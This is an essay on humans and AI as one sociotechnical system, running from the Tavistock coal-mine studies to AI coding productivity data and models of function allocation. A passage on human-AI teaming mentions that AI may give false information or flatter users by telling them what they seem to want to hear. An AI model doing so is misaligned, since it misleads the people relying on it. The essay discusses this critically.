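# Humans and AI as one sociotechnical system: roles, supervision, and co-development versus outsourcing

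## Where the idea of a sociotechnical system comes from

A sociotechnical system is a group of people, their organisation and their technology, considered as one unit that does a job. Examples include a coal mine, a hospital ward with its monitors and shift rota, and a software company whose programmers hand part of their work to an AI system. The unit succeeds or fails as a whole, so a manager who buys a better machine and designs everyone's job around it may get much less out of it than its makers promised. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London centre for the study of groups and organisations, developed the idea in British coal mines from 1949 onwards. Others now apply it to people who work with AI, who face the same practical problems of deciding who does which part of the work and noticing when a part goes wrong.

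### What mechanisation did to the miners

Before mechanisation, small groups of miners managed themselves and were responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. Longwall mining ended this by dividing the cycle among three shifts, which worked a coal face some eighty yards long. The first shift undercut the coal with an electric machine and broke it loose with explosives, the second shovelled it on to a conveyor and propped the roof, and the third moved the conveyor forward and extended the tunnels. Each man now had a single task. How hard it was depended on how the previous shift had left the face, but that shift had gone home, so supervisors had to coordinate the cycle.

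Three decades later, Eric Trist, a founding member of the Institute, recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) a newly nationalised industry in which output did not rise in step with mechanisation, disputes were frequent and men were leaving for the factories. Among those who stayed, absence averaged 20 per cent. These conditions were industry-wide, and an industry losing men to more attractive jobs might have had trouble with absence and morale under any method of mining. In 1951 Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner who was training at the Institute, published the paper that started the field, on the social and psychological consequences of the longwall method. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast episode about the paper, presents it as a study of how a change of technology broke up the miners' social structure.

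Bamforth went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that men in a new seam, the Haighmoor, were swapping roles and shifts among themselves with very little supervision. Absence was low, accidents were rare and output was high. The men had proposed the arrangement themselves, based on how small groups worked before the machines came. The regional coal board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper. Its members feared that miners elsewhere would come to expect the same, and they believed that self-managing groups could never run a longwall.

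### Two ways of working the same coal

They were wrong about longwalls, as the researchers found in the Durham coalfield. Teams of forty to fifty men there already ran an ordinary three-shift longwall as one self-managing group, which was known locally as composite working. *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revision by Trist, Higgin and colleagues of two chapters from their 1963 book on the mines, compares one composite panel (a pair of faces with a tunnel between them) with a conventional panel in the same seam at a neighbouring pit. Both panels had the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the conventional panel, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. The 41 men of the composite panel shared one pay packet equally and moved between tasks and shifts by their own scheme.

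| Measure, from Trist and colleagues | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Shifts missed, all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed, no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Cycles behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks before the team first lost a cut | 12 | 65 |

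The raw tonnage overstates the advantage of the composite panel, which had thicker coal (26 inches against 21) and better haulage. After adjusting for both, the second row shows that the composite panel did about a fifth better, compared with about half better in raw tonnage. Trist later summarised the difference as 25 per cent more output, which is close to the adjusted figure. He also said that the two faces were similar in every respect except organisation, a stronger claim than the original comparison supports.

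The conventional panel lost output to work outside the normal cycle, which took up 32 per cent of the men's time at the face. Unavoidable causes accounted for 7 percentage points of this, and the other 25 were work that one group had made for another. Cuttermen, who earned by the yard, did not mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. The fillers left an average of 11 per cent of the coal on the face, and the pullers, who moved the conveyor, had to clear it before they could start. Nobody complained, because the extra work brought extra pay. On the composite panel, such work took less than one per cent of the time. A shift that finished early there went straight on to the next task, which on the conventional panel would have been somebody else's job.

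The supervisors' jobs changed too. On the conventional panel, deputies, the lowest rank of official, spent most of their time patching up breakdowns and bargaining over a price list of 170 items, while the composite panel's list had seven. Some deputies felt that their jobs had vanished, and one of the three overmen above them was no longer needed.

Trist and colleagues concede that one panel of each kind is weak evidence for a general law. They claim to have established the direction of the difference but make no firm claim about its size. They expect the better conventional faces to outproduce the poorer composite ones.

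### Was it the pay?

The two panels differed in how the men were paid as well as in how they organised their work, so a critic could argue that pay explains differences in their results. In *Job redesign*, his doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Kelly (1979) tested the main theories of job redesign, including the sociotechnical one, against cases from the literature and some of his own. He concluded that for most employees the gains came from pay, control, the elimination of labour and better methods, rather than from the work itself. He also argued that enthusiasts overlook harms to workers, such as harder work and lost jobs. Kelly acknowledged that his own theory had methodological and conceptual shortcomings, but he thought it explained the cases better than its rivals.

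Kelly's explanation fits the Durham panels uncomfortably well in places. Output determined 42 per cent of what a composite miner could earn, so the whole team lost money when the cycle stalled, while a conventional miner could earn extra from the disorder. A new pay scheme alone would presumably have stopped some of the made work. The composite team also sped up whenever the cycle fell behind, which looks much like the harder work Kelly had in mind. His point about eliminating labour fits less well, since the composite panel had three more men at the face, although an overman did lose his post under the composite system.

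The best reply comes from a second comparison by Trist and colleagues, between the composite panel and another composite panel beside it. The two teams worked the same seam with the same equipment, under the same pay agreement and with equal shares, but they had developed different habits. On No. 1 Panel each man tended to stick to one task and one workplace, while on No. 2 Panel the men rotated freely. No. 2 Panel consistently got out 2 to 3 per cent more of the available coal, or 20 to 30 tons a week. The larger difference appeared when the seam deteriorated and the load on the men rose. One-day absences doubled on No. 1 Panel but hardly changed on No. 2. Trist and colleagues trace this to how each team handled a backlog. Men on No. 1 Panel refused to pass any of it on to the next shift, so whichever shift inherited the trouble had to clear all of it, whereas No. 2 Panel cleared it over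 two or three shifts.

So organisation still made a difference when pay was constant. The effect on output was small, but the effect on how hard the work was on the men was clearer. We still don't know how much of the big gap in the first comparison came from pay, because both of these panels were composite and we can't infer from them how a conventional team would have behaved on a composite wage.

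Other evidence is indirect. In the East Midlands, Trist reports, self-managing groups on a flat day wage with no bonus were unusually productive, but they were also using a new method of continuous mining. That experiment collapsed after the union negotiated special pay for the operators of new equipment, which split the groups. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, found that group autonomy in British mining outlasted a series of changes in payment and technology, and that miners lost it only to full automation with built-in surveillance. If so, the groups were more than a by-product of one bonus scheme. For other industries, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Sociotechnical Interventions* (1989) pooled 17 studies because the average effect of such redesigns was still very uncertain, despite a record of official success. It examined both group autonomy and added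 pay as possible influences on the result, which is the right approach because the two are so often introduced together.

Setting pay against organisation is also slightly misleading, because a pay scheme is part of how people organise work. Kelly's argument seriously weakens the claim that people produce more because their work has become more satisfying, but it does much less to weaken the claim that the same machinery gives different results under different arrangements of people. The idea of a sociotechnical system depends on the second claim.

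### Joint optimisation, and three rules for design

In Trist's terms, a work organisation has a technical subsystem, roughly the equipment and the methods for using it, and a social subsystem, the people with their roles, groups, pay and supervision. Output and job satisfaction depend on how well the two subsystems fit together. Joint optimisation means designing both together, because optimising one alone can harm the whole. In the 1950s, by contrast, engineers usually designed whatever organisation the technology seemed to require, and managers tried afterwards to make up for the harm to workers with better conditions or friendlier relations.

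The phrase "joint optimisation" is still used, with a slightly different meaning. STS Roundtable's *STS Principles for the temporary sociotechnical system* (2026), a handout for a panel discussion on working with robots and AI, describes it as making the combined performance exceed what either side could achieve alone. This is a stronger requirement than the one from the mines. Designing two things together should give the best combination available, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the combination will outperform the machine or the person working alone.

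In 1976 the British social scientist Albert Cherns turned the approach into a list of principles for designers. Three of them matter most for what follows.

The first is to specify no more than is essential. A designer should be exact about what the work must achieve but should seldom prescribe how people do it. In an extreme example from 1953, at a textile mill in Ahmedabad, India, the Tavistock researcher A. K. Rice only mentioned, through an interpreter, that a group of workers might take responsibility for a group of looms. The workers came back the next day with a complete scheme. According to Trist, the mill's automatic loom sheds were still using the group method and performing well decades later.

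Cherns also held that people should correct errors as near as possible to where they arise. When the fillers left coal behind, however, the pullers discovered it only a shift later, when the men responsible had gone home and it was blocking somebody else's job. On the composite panel, the men cleared the face completely before handing it over, because any mess would reduce their own pay and quite possibly get in their way on their next shift.

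The last of the three is that design is never finished. No. 2 Panel had made free rotation its habit, yet when the roof got worse the team kept the most critical jobs for its most experienced men and sent no substitutes to cutting or pulling. Nobody had written that rule down in advance. Neglect can undo a design as well: in the Ahmedabad sheds without automatic looms, training lapsed, new middle managers arrived who knew little of what had happened, and the old ways gradually returned. (The STS Roundtable handout lists iterative design among its principles that are "new" for human-robot teams. Cherns had it fifty years earlier.)

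### From the mining machine to the AI agent

A coal-cutting machine did one task wherever the men placed it, and people decided everything else, including what to do next and how to deal with a bad roof. By the end of the 1950s the Tavistock researchers were studying chemical plants and power stations, where the process largely ran itself and workers monitored and adjusted it from outside. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with limited human input, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Unlike a coal cutter, it can be given a whole task. An accountant can ask an agent in ordinary language to find out why last month's sales figures do not add up and to correct the report. The agent then opens files, runs calculations and chooses each further step based on the last result.

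A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other's work to make a shared product. The accountant and the agent form a team if she relies on its calculations and those calculations depend on what she knows about the accounts. The word "team" does not imply that the AI is a colleague. Some researchers go further and treat the person and the machine as a joint cognitive system, a single unit that does the thinking.

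Cherns's principles also apply to AI agents, though for somewhat different reasons. Giving an agent a goal and a few limits seems to follow the principle of specifying no more than is essential. In the mine, however, the reason to leave the method open was that the men knew the coal face, shared the pay and had to work the next shift with the face as they had left it. An agent has no comparable stake in the result. Errors can also start in a step that no person watched, which makes them harder to correct near their source. The STS Roundtable handout accordingly includes a principle, absent from its older set, on human oversight and intervention when an AI system behaves in unexpected or inscrutable ways. Engineers could largely settle function allocation, the decision about which parts of a task go to people and which to machines, when they installed a coal cutter, but the user of an agent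 can change it with every instruction.

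## Why treat people and AI as one system

A test of an AI agent alone reveals little about how well the agent and its user will do a job together. The argument for studying them as one system has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The result of shared work depends on how the parts interact, as well as on how good each part is.
2. Changing one part changes the work that the other parts have to do.
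3. Anyone who wants to know how well or how safely the work gets done therefore has to measure the whole.

The most important claim is that a change in one part changes the work of the others. A manager who tests a new tool and times the people separately may therefore misjudge how they will perform together. On the Durham longwall, for example, a cutterman paid by the yard could earn well and still leave coal that held up a later shift. Similarly, a monitoring system that catches nearly every fault in its engineers' tests may still make a plant more dangerous if the operators stop checking for faults themselves.

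Tests of single parts are still useful for finding which part caused a bad result. The argument is also weaker where the parts hardly affect one another. If ten clerks answer separate letters and one gets a better tool, the office's output is the sum of what the ten produce.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods introduced the term "cognitive systems engineering" in 1983 for the study of people and technology in work where mistakes can be disastrous. The field grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Existing safety theories could not explain how the operators had become so confused about the state of the plant. Hollnagel and Woods treated a person and a computer as a joint cognitive system, a single unit that does mental work such as noticing, remembering and deciding. Designers had usually treated them as two systems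 and tried to improve the exchange between them.

In a 1995 paper, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how an airliner's crew handle its landing speeds. A wing shaped for fast cruising cannot hold the plane up at landing speed, so the pilots extend flaps and slats in stages as they slow down. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. Before the descent, the crew work out the weight, find the card for that weight in a booklet and prop it up where both pilots can see it. They then slide small markers, called speed bugs, around the rims of their airspeed dials to the speeds listed on the card. During the approach, the pilot who is flying watches the needle move towards the next marker and calls for the next flap setting before the needle reaches it.

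Neither pilot has to keep the numbers in mind, because the card and the markers store them. A pilot only has to glance at the distance between a needle and a marker. When Hutchins wrote that the cockpit remembers its speeds, he meant that the crew and their instruments together store and retrieve the information, not that a cockpit has a mind. The pilots might do poorly on a test of their memory for speeds, but their scores would be almost useless for predicting whether they land safely. If a designer replaced the dial with a digital readout, the pilots would have the same information about their speed but would need to recall a number and subtract.

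Hutchins described a procedure that works but did not measure how much better it works than another. Software development offers more data on how changing one part of a system affects the output of the whole.

### Faster coding, slightly faster delivery

Suppose a team needs ten weeks to deliver a new feature, three of them for writing code and seven for agreeing what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing. If an AI tool makes coding three times faster, coding takes one week and delivery takes eight, so delivery is 10/8, or 1.25, times faster. In general, if coding takes a share *s* of the time and becomes *k* times faster, delivery becomes 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*) times faster, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Even instant coding would leave the other seven weeks, so the speed-up can never exceed 10/7, or about 1.43.

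The calculation assumes that the other seven weeks stay the same, but they may not. Suppose review used to take two of those weeks. If it now takes three, because there is more code or because nobody on the team wrote it, delivery takes nine weeks and the speed-up shrinks to 1.11. If review takes four weeks, the gain disappears. The other work could also take less time, because a team that can try out a design in a day may spend less time arguing about it beforehand.

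Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of such a gain reaches the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, by combining public activity records with Microsoft's internal data on who used its Copilot tools. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take a whole task and return a finished proposal.

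Developers tend to adopt a new tool when they are already busy, so simply comparing adopters with everyone else would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had submitted work on the corresponding date one year earlier and had been about equally active in the twelve weeks before it. They used the earlier year because many developers in the same year were probably using AI without leaving any public trace. They then tracked the difference between the two for about thirty weeks after adoption. As a check, they ran the same procedure on two non-AI coding tools and found very small effects.

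The results cover successive stages of software production. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review a change and accept it into the project, and a release is a numbered version for users.

| Stage | Output with all three generations of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
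| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180 per cent, while releases rose by 30 per cent. The gain shrinks in the same way for each generation of tools taken separately. Autocomplete, for example, raised lines of code by 228 per cent, commits by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent. After the initial large drop from lines to files, the steepest fall in the table is between pull requests and projects. According to Demirer and colleagues, the tools no longer take part in the work beyond that point.

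They explain the pattern by weak links: human effort at the later stages limits how much use anyone can make of the extra code. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with effort such as review. If the earlier output grows by a factor *A* and the effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(θ*A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output in the result, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more code can make up for less human effort. When σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to the delivery-time calculation, and tripling coding with a weight of 0.3 again gives 1.25. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes code an even poorer substitute for effort. With the same inputs, output then rises to only 1.12 times its original level, and unlimited code would raise it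 to no more than 1.13 times.

The formula treats people's effort at the later stages as fixed, which Demirer and colleagues call a significant simplification. Developers who save time on coding can spend some of it on review, and a firm can reorganise the later stages around the new tool, as joint optimisation would recommend. So the model describes a team's first months with a tool better than it describes what the team might eventually gain from it.

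The figure for releases also has weaknesses. Because the study compares each developer's releases with her earlier average, it must leave out everyone who released nothing in the weeks before adoption, including developers who made their first release with an agent's help. Of the 57,377 adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent in the analysis of commits, only 7,335 remain in the analysis of releases, so the 180 and the 30 per cent partly describe different people. The study also counts a major new version and a small fix equally. Its records cover only public projects, which excludes most software that firms write for their own use. The adopters took up their agents in 2025, so newer models may do better.

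Some of the gain may therefore be hidden, but evidence from outside GitHub makes it unlikely that all of it is. Demirer and colleagues also looked at the app stores of Apple and Google, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, an older site for free software. More new apps have been released since mid-2025, although SourceForge has seen hardly any increase. Total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise on any of the four, and a growing share of the apps found almost no users. Either the additional apps are poor or people need longer to discover them. The data can't show which, but if discovery is the problem, the bottleneck has moved outside the software team.

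The share of code that AI writes can be much larger than the resulting gain in output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) applied a classifier trained to recognise AI-written code to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but raised output, measured in code contributions, by only 3.6 per cent. Presumably much of the AI's code replaced code that the developers would have written themselves. By contrast, Demirer and colleagues found a large rise in commits. The two studies used different methods, and the size of the effect on coding itself is still uncertain.

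### Who may correct the machine

Demirer and colleagues inferred the human bottleneck from the pattern of output, without observing code review. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) studied two companies more closely, through interviews and group discussions about predictive maintenance, in which software analyzes sensor data for signs that a machine is about to fail.

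One case is a German carmaker's chassis division, which had about 1,500 staff and was still setting up its system. Herrmann interviewed a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner there. In testing, the software raised many false alarms. An operator had to inspect the machine on site after each warning, so operators began collecting the warnings and deciding which ones were urgent. They also had to document what they did, in addition to starting and stopping the plant, preparing production runs and doing basic repairs. The other case is a pump manufacturer whose customer service team already used machine learning to spot unusual readings from pumps at customers' sites.

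AI designers often speak of keeping a human in the loop, meaning that someone checks the output and can override it. Herrmann and Pfeiffer extended the phrase to "keeping the organization in the loop". The power to override an alarm does little good if the person who holds it has no time to check the alarm, if her supervisor resents the delay, or if the service team cannot understand why she overrode it. Managers therefore have to decide who may adjust the system's output and under what conditions, train and support those people, and inform others whom the decision affects. They also have to watch for recurring corrections, which suggest that the system itself needs changing.

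Herrmann describes ten patterns for organising such work. Three of them give very different answers to the question of who may correct the software:

- **Top-down control.** A few authorised "key users" make all adjustments and decide who does which repair and when. Middle managers at the carmaker considered this because they feared that employees would alter the warning thresholds to spare themselves work. Critics in the interviews replied that key users would be overloaded and would know too little about the individual machines.
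- **Bottom-up improvement.** The operators try out changes themselves, on a provisional basis. A group of experienced operators, foremen and specialists then checks the changes against past cases and decides whether to keep them. Decisions may become informal and hard to trace, which managers could experience as a loss of control.
- **Appropriation.** At the pump manufacturer, technicians and data analysts work out together why the AI flagged a reading. Once they understand it, they write a new rule into the older, rule-based software, which can display the reason for each warning. This looks like extra work, but it leaves the staff with an explanation they can use again.

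The carmaker's managers had much the same worry as the coal board officials who doubted that miners could run a longwall themselves. Cherns advised correcting errors near their source, which favours the bottom-up pattern because the machine's operator is the first to learn that a warning was false.

The cases show that one piece of software can create new work and that people in the same firm can disagree about how to organise it, but not which arrangement prevents more breakdowns. The carmaker's staff were discussing options, and nobody ran two of them side by side, as was done in the Durham pits. Herrmann states that the patterns are "not empirically derived or substantiated" and leaves measuring success to later work. He also judges them by the goals of human-centred AI, which include workers' autonomy and skill development, and this is partly why bottom-up improvement does well in his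 assessment.

Herrmann's organisation lies between the individual user and society. Xu and Gao (2024), in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, extend joint optimisation to four levels: the individual, the organisation, the ecosystem of connected organisations and society. This helps with problems that no single firm can solve, such as traffic systems in which many companies' vehicles and equipment depend on one another. But Xu and Gao built the framework from a literature review, and their case study applies it to current human-centred AI practice as a whole, so the case study does not test whether any workplace or city does better by following the framework.

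### Could any result refute the claim?

Critics could object that a framework covering everything from one user's screen to the whole of society excludes nothing. Everything affects everything else to some degree, so an analyst can always explain a tool's success or failure afterwards by how well its parts interacted.

The general advice to "look at the whole" can't be refuted, so it should be judged by whether it leads people to things they would otherwise miss. But particular versions of it can be wrong. Demirer and colleagues call the shrinking of gains from stage to stage a specific, testable prediction. If releases had risen as much as commits, that would have been strong evidence against it.

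In their model, a gain shrinks on its way to the final product whether code is a good or a poor substitute for human effort, so a decline alone would not show which it is. Where the loss occurs is more informative. If code is a poor substitute, the first stage after the improvement should absorb most of the loss. The same improvement should also raise final output more when it comes nearer the end of the process. A firm could test this by giving some teams help with coding and others equally effective help with preparing releases.

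Herrmann's chapter implies another limit, because he expects the organisational effort to be small when one person uses AI at a separate workstation, for a task that depends on nobody else and needs little quality control. He offers this as an untested hypothesis. If it holds, a firm could predict where testing the tool and its user would be enough, and where it would have to study the wider organisation.

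### Who answers for a system?

An AI system cannot be held accountable, which may be convenient for people who want to avoid blame. After a faulty release, the programmer can blame the agent, the reviewer can blame the amount of code, and the manager can blame the company that sold the tool. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) favour treating AI systems as full team members, but they concede that an AI cannot be entirely responsible for its decisions and that this leaves the division of responsibility within a team unclear.

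Explaining a result and being responsible for it are separate matters. The composite team at Durham was jointly responsible for the whole cycle, whereas on the conventional panel nobody was responsible for the coal left lying between one task and the next. So a strict division of work can leave responsibility unassigned as easily as a shared one. However, the mines don't show how to handle an AI agent's share of responsibility, because every miner could lose money and an agent cannot, so a person has to take that share.

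Herrmann's patterns show why it matters which person is responsible for a decision. Key users are easy to name after a mistake, but they may lack the knowledge that would have prevented it. The operators have that knowledge, but their informal decisions may leave no record of who agreed to what. Looking at the whole system helps establish whether the person named as responsible had the time, information and authority to make a better decision, though it does not settle who should answer for a failure.

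### Tool or teammate

Some writers fear that talk of human-AI teams presents a machine as a colleague, and research on human-agent teaming has encouraged that idea. The 2019 paper by van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues, which develops software for military teams of people and machines, describes an approach in which the two behave as equal partners. The approach is meant to keep people in meaningful control of machines that can act alone for long periods. This requires team members to share beliefs about the task and to be able to predict and redirect one another's actions. The paper's surveillance example looks more like supervision than equality, because a swarm of drones plans its own flight paths and a base commander takes over when something happens that the drones cannot handle.

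Lou and colleagues argue that people get too little out of AI because they hesitate to accept it as a genuine team member. But their own list of differences between AI and human teammates includes good reasons to hesitate. An AI system cannot take full responsibility, and it may produce false information or give users false confidence by telling them what they seem to want to hear.

Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, take a middle position. They agree with the objectors that present AI doesn't fit the usual definitions of a team, which require shared understanding and common goals, because it has no consciousness, intentions or inherent grasp of a goal. They still want to use the word "team", because AI contributes to what the group produces and because people can use their ordinary social skills with a system that behaves like a person. In effect,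 they replace shared understanding with complementary contributions in the definition, and much of the remaining dispute is then about what "team" should mean.

Whether people call AI a teammate or a tool can still influence how they organise the work. Herrmann imagines a maintenance system as a teammate that joins the operators' meeting, justifies its warning and discusses what to do, while people keep the final decision. He contrasts this with the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's preference for thinking of AI as a powerful tool. An operator with such a tool would read the warning and draw her own conclusions without a meeting. This requires little of the organisation and protects her autonomy, but it may leave her alone with a system too complex for one person to judge.

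The case for studying people and AI as one system doesn't depend on whether AI is a tool or a colleague. The plastic markers called speed bugs are part of the system that lands an airliner, though nobody considers them colleagues. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, AI either multiplies human effort or produces output that people must review, and the calculation requires no assumption about AI's goals or beliefs. Richter and Schwabe report that when digital agents assisted individual participants in brainstorming, the participants became free riders and contributed less than in traditional meetings. Adding the agents changed what people did, which would be just as true if everyone had called them tools.

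The claim that people should treat AI as a teammate needs separate evidence that doing so improves the joint result. Richter and Schwabe offer propositions and research questions, and Lou and colleagues provide a review and a research agenda. A direct test would give several groups the same software and task, and vary only whether they are told to treat the software as a colleague or as a tool.

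## Assigning roles to people and AI

Somebody has to decide which parts of a job to give an AI agent, whether people call it a tool or a colleague. Consider an analyst at an education ministry who has two weeks to write a policy brief on banning phones in schools. Her AI agent can search databases, read papers and draft text. Her literature review has five steps: find studies, screen out irrelevant ones, extract the results, weigh conflicting studies, and recommend a policy to the minister. Three well-known approaches to function allocation, from 1951, 2000 and 2014, would divide these steps differently.

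### Fitts's list

In 1951 ten psychologists advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on research for future air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, asked which functions human operators should perform and which they should leave to machines. They concluded that each side surpassed the other in six respects:

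| People did better at | Machines of the time did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint signals | Speed |
| Perceiving patterns | Power |
| Improvising | Routine work |
| Storing information for a long time | Storing information briefly |
| Induction (reasoning from cases to a rule) | Deduction (reasoning from a rule to a case) |
| Recalling the right information when they need it | Doing several things at once |

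The approach later became known as MABA-MABA, for "Men Are Better At, Machines Are Better At", as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts.

Using this list, the analyst would let the agent find studies and extract results, because both tasks are fast, repetitive work. She would weigh the evidence and write the recommendation herself. Screening is harder to assign. Recognising that a paper about "classroom devices" is really about phones takes the kind of perception that Fitts and colleagues assigned to people, but doing it for 2,000 abstracts is routine. Language models can now handle both the perception and the repetition. Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do, so anyone who uses the list has to revise it as machines improve.

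Beyond the list, Fitts and colleagues described four possible arrangements, ranging from fully automatic control to human controllers with better displays and computers. They were especially wary of having a machine do the work while a person watches in case it fails. People who have little to do become bored and inattentive, and a controller who has not followed the traffic cannot sensibly take over in an emergency. They therefore wanted machines to monitor people, and people to have active, interesting tasks. They admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. But they noticed that the tasks left to a person affect how well she performs them, which a comparison of abilities can easily miss.

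### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, treated automation as a matter of degree rather than a choice between person and machine. They divided a system's work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each of these functions to a different level.

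Their scale for decisions has ten levels. At the lowest, the computer offers no help. At middle levels, it suggests one option, carries out its suggestion if the person approves, or gives her a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. At higher levels, it acts first and informs her afterwards, and at the highest it decides and acts without involving her. A system can gather information with no human help and still leave every decision to a person.

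To choose the levels of automation, a designer starts with a provisional setting and considers whether it would overload the person, keep her from understanding what is going on, make her complacent, or erode her skills. The designer also considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision could do, and then adjusts the levels.

The analyst would probably automate most of the search. She might also let the agent summarise the papers, as long as she could still follow the evidence well enough to notice a bad summary. She would automate little of the recommendation, letting the agent offer options at most, because a mistake could affect every school in the country.

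All four functions also occur within a single step. To screen an abstract, the agent must read it, assess its relevance, decide whether to exclude it and, if so, remove it from the list. The analyst can therefore let the agent assess every abstract but require her approval before it excludes one. Fitts's list doesn't allow for this kind of division, because it assigns each ability to either people or machines.

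Real work is less orderly than the four functions suggest. While weighing the evidence, for instance, the analyst may realise that she has nothing on rural schools and go back to the search. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with another researcher's criticism that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, in which case the models' predictions fail to match practice. A designer can still use the four functions as a checklist of choices, but should be cautious about using them to predict what people will do.

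### The work that automation creates

Allocation by ability relies on substitution, the assumption that a designer can move a function from a person to a machine without changing the rest of the person's job. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject this assumption, arguing that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They conclude that deciding "who does what", however carefully, cannot help people and machines coordinate. They ask instead how to make the two "get along together".

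Suppose the analyst takes two days to screen 2,000 abstracts and the agent takes an hour. The analyst gains less than two days, because she has to write down her criteria for relevance, check some of the exclusions and find out why the agent dropped a study that the minister's adviser knows. She also loses the familiarity with the field that comes from reading the abstracts, which may make it harder for her to weigh the studies later, even though that step wasn't automated. False alarms similarly made extra work for the German carmaker's operators.

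The objection damages Fitts's list more than the four functions. Parasuraman and colleagues had already said that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, and can impose new coordination demands, so their designer has to consider workload and complacency before settling on a level of automation. But they still start from the functions and treat changes in the person's work as consequences to check afterwards.

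Comparing abilities remains useful for ruling out bad assignments. If the agent cannot open half the relevant papers, better coordination won't help. If it copies figures incorrectly one time in five, the analyst needs to know before she relies on its tables. But the error rate can't tell her how her job will change once the agent takes over the copying. Dekker and Woods identified this problem, but designers still needed a method for predicting such changes.

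### Coactive design

Johnson and colleagues offered such a method in *Coactive Design* (2014), which they developed for people working with robots. It is based on interdependence, the ways in which one party's work needs, or is helped by, the other's. A designer proceeds roughly as follows:

1. List the subtasks and the abilities that each one requires.
2. Consider each party in turn as the one who performs the subtask. Mark whether it can do all of it reliably, do all of it but with some risk of failure, contribute only with help, or not do it at all.
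3. Mark what the other party could add. Its help may be essential, may make the result more reliable, may only make the work more efficient, or may be impossible.
4. For each combination worth supporting, work out what the parties must be able to observe about each other, predict about each other and direct in each other's work.

In the search for studies, for example, the agent can do all the work but may miss some papers. The analyst can make the search more reliable because she knows that older studies use the term "mobile devices" rather than "smartphones". To help, she must be able to *observe* the agent's search terms and the databases it has covered, and to *direct* it by adding a term halfway through without restarting the search. She must also be able to *predict* what it will do on its own, such as setting aside any paper it can't classify rather than discarding it without telling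 her.

The designer then reverses the roles. The analyst could also do the search herself, more slowly, while the agent suggests terms. When she weighs the evidence, the agent can help by looking for studies that contradict her draft conclusion. The agent must be able to see the draft to do this, so the requirement to be observable applies to her as well.

The three approaches agree on much of the division of labour but differ in what else they tell her to arrange:

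| Step | Fitts's list | Four functions | Coactive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the studies | Agent | High automation | Agent searches and shows its terms; analyst adds missing ones |
| Screen them | Unclear | Agent recommends exclusions; analyst approves them | Agent sets aside doubtful papers; analyst settles them and revises the rule |
| Extract the results | Agent | High automation if the agent proves reliable | Agent links each figure to its passage; analyst checks a sample |
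| Weigh the evidence | Analyst | Low automation | Analyst weighs it; agent looks for contrary studies |
| Recommend a policy | Analyst | Low automation or none | Analyst decides; agent shows which claims depend on which studies |

Suppose the agent overlooks every study that uses the term "mobile devices". An analyst who followed Fitts's list would have handed over the search and might never learn of the omission. A designer using the four functions could lower the level of automation if they knew the agent's searches were unreliable, but the level alone doesn't specify what the analyst needs to see. Coactive design leads directly to the display of search terms, where the analyst could spot the omission.

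This extra coordination takes time. If the analyst studies every query, she may as well run the search herself. Step 3 reduces this problem by letting her decline help that would bring only a small improvement. The method also depends on someone marking the abilities correctly in step 2, so it still needs the kind of comparison that Fitts and colleagues made.

As evidence, Johnson and colleagues presented their results from the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military research agency. Their team finished first out of 26. This is encouraging, but one win isn't enough to separate the effect of the method from the skill of the engineers who used it.

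### Adviser, coach or delegate

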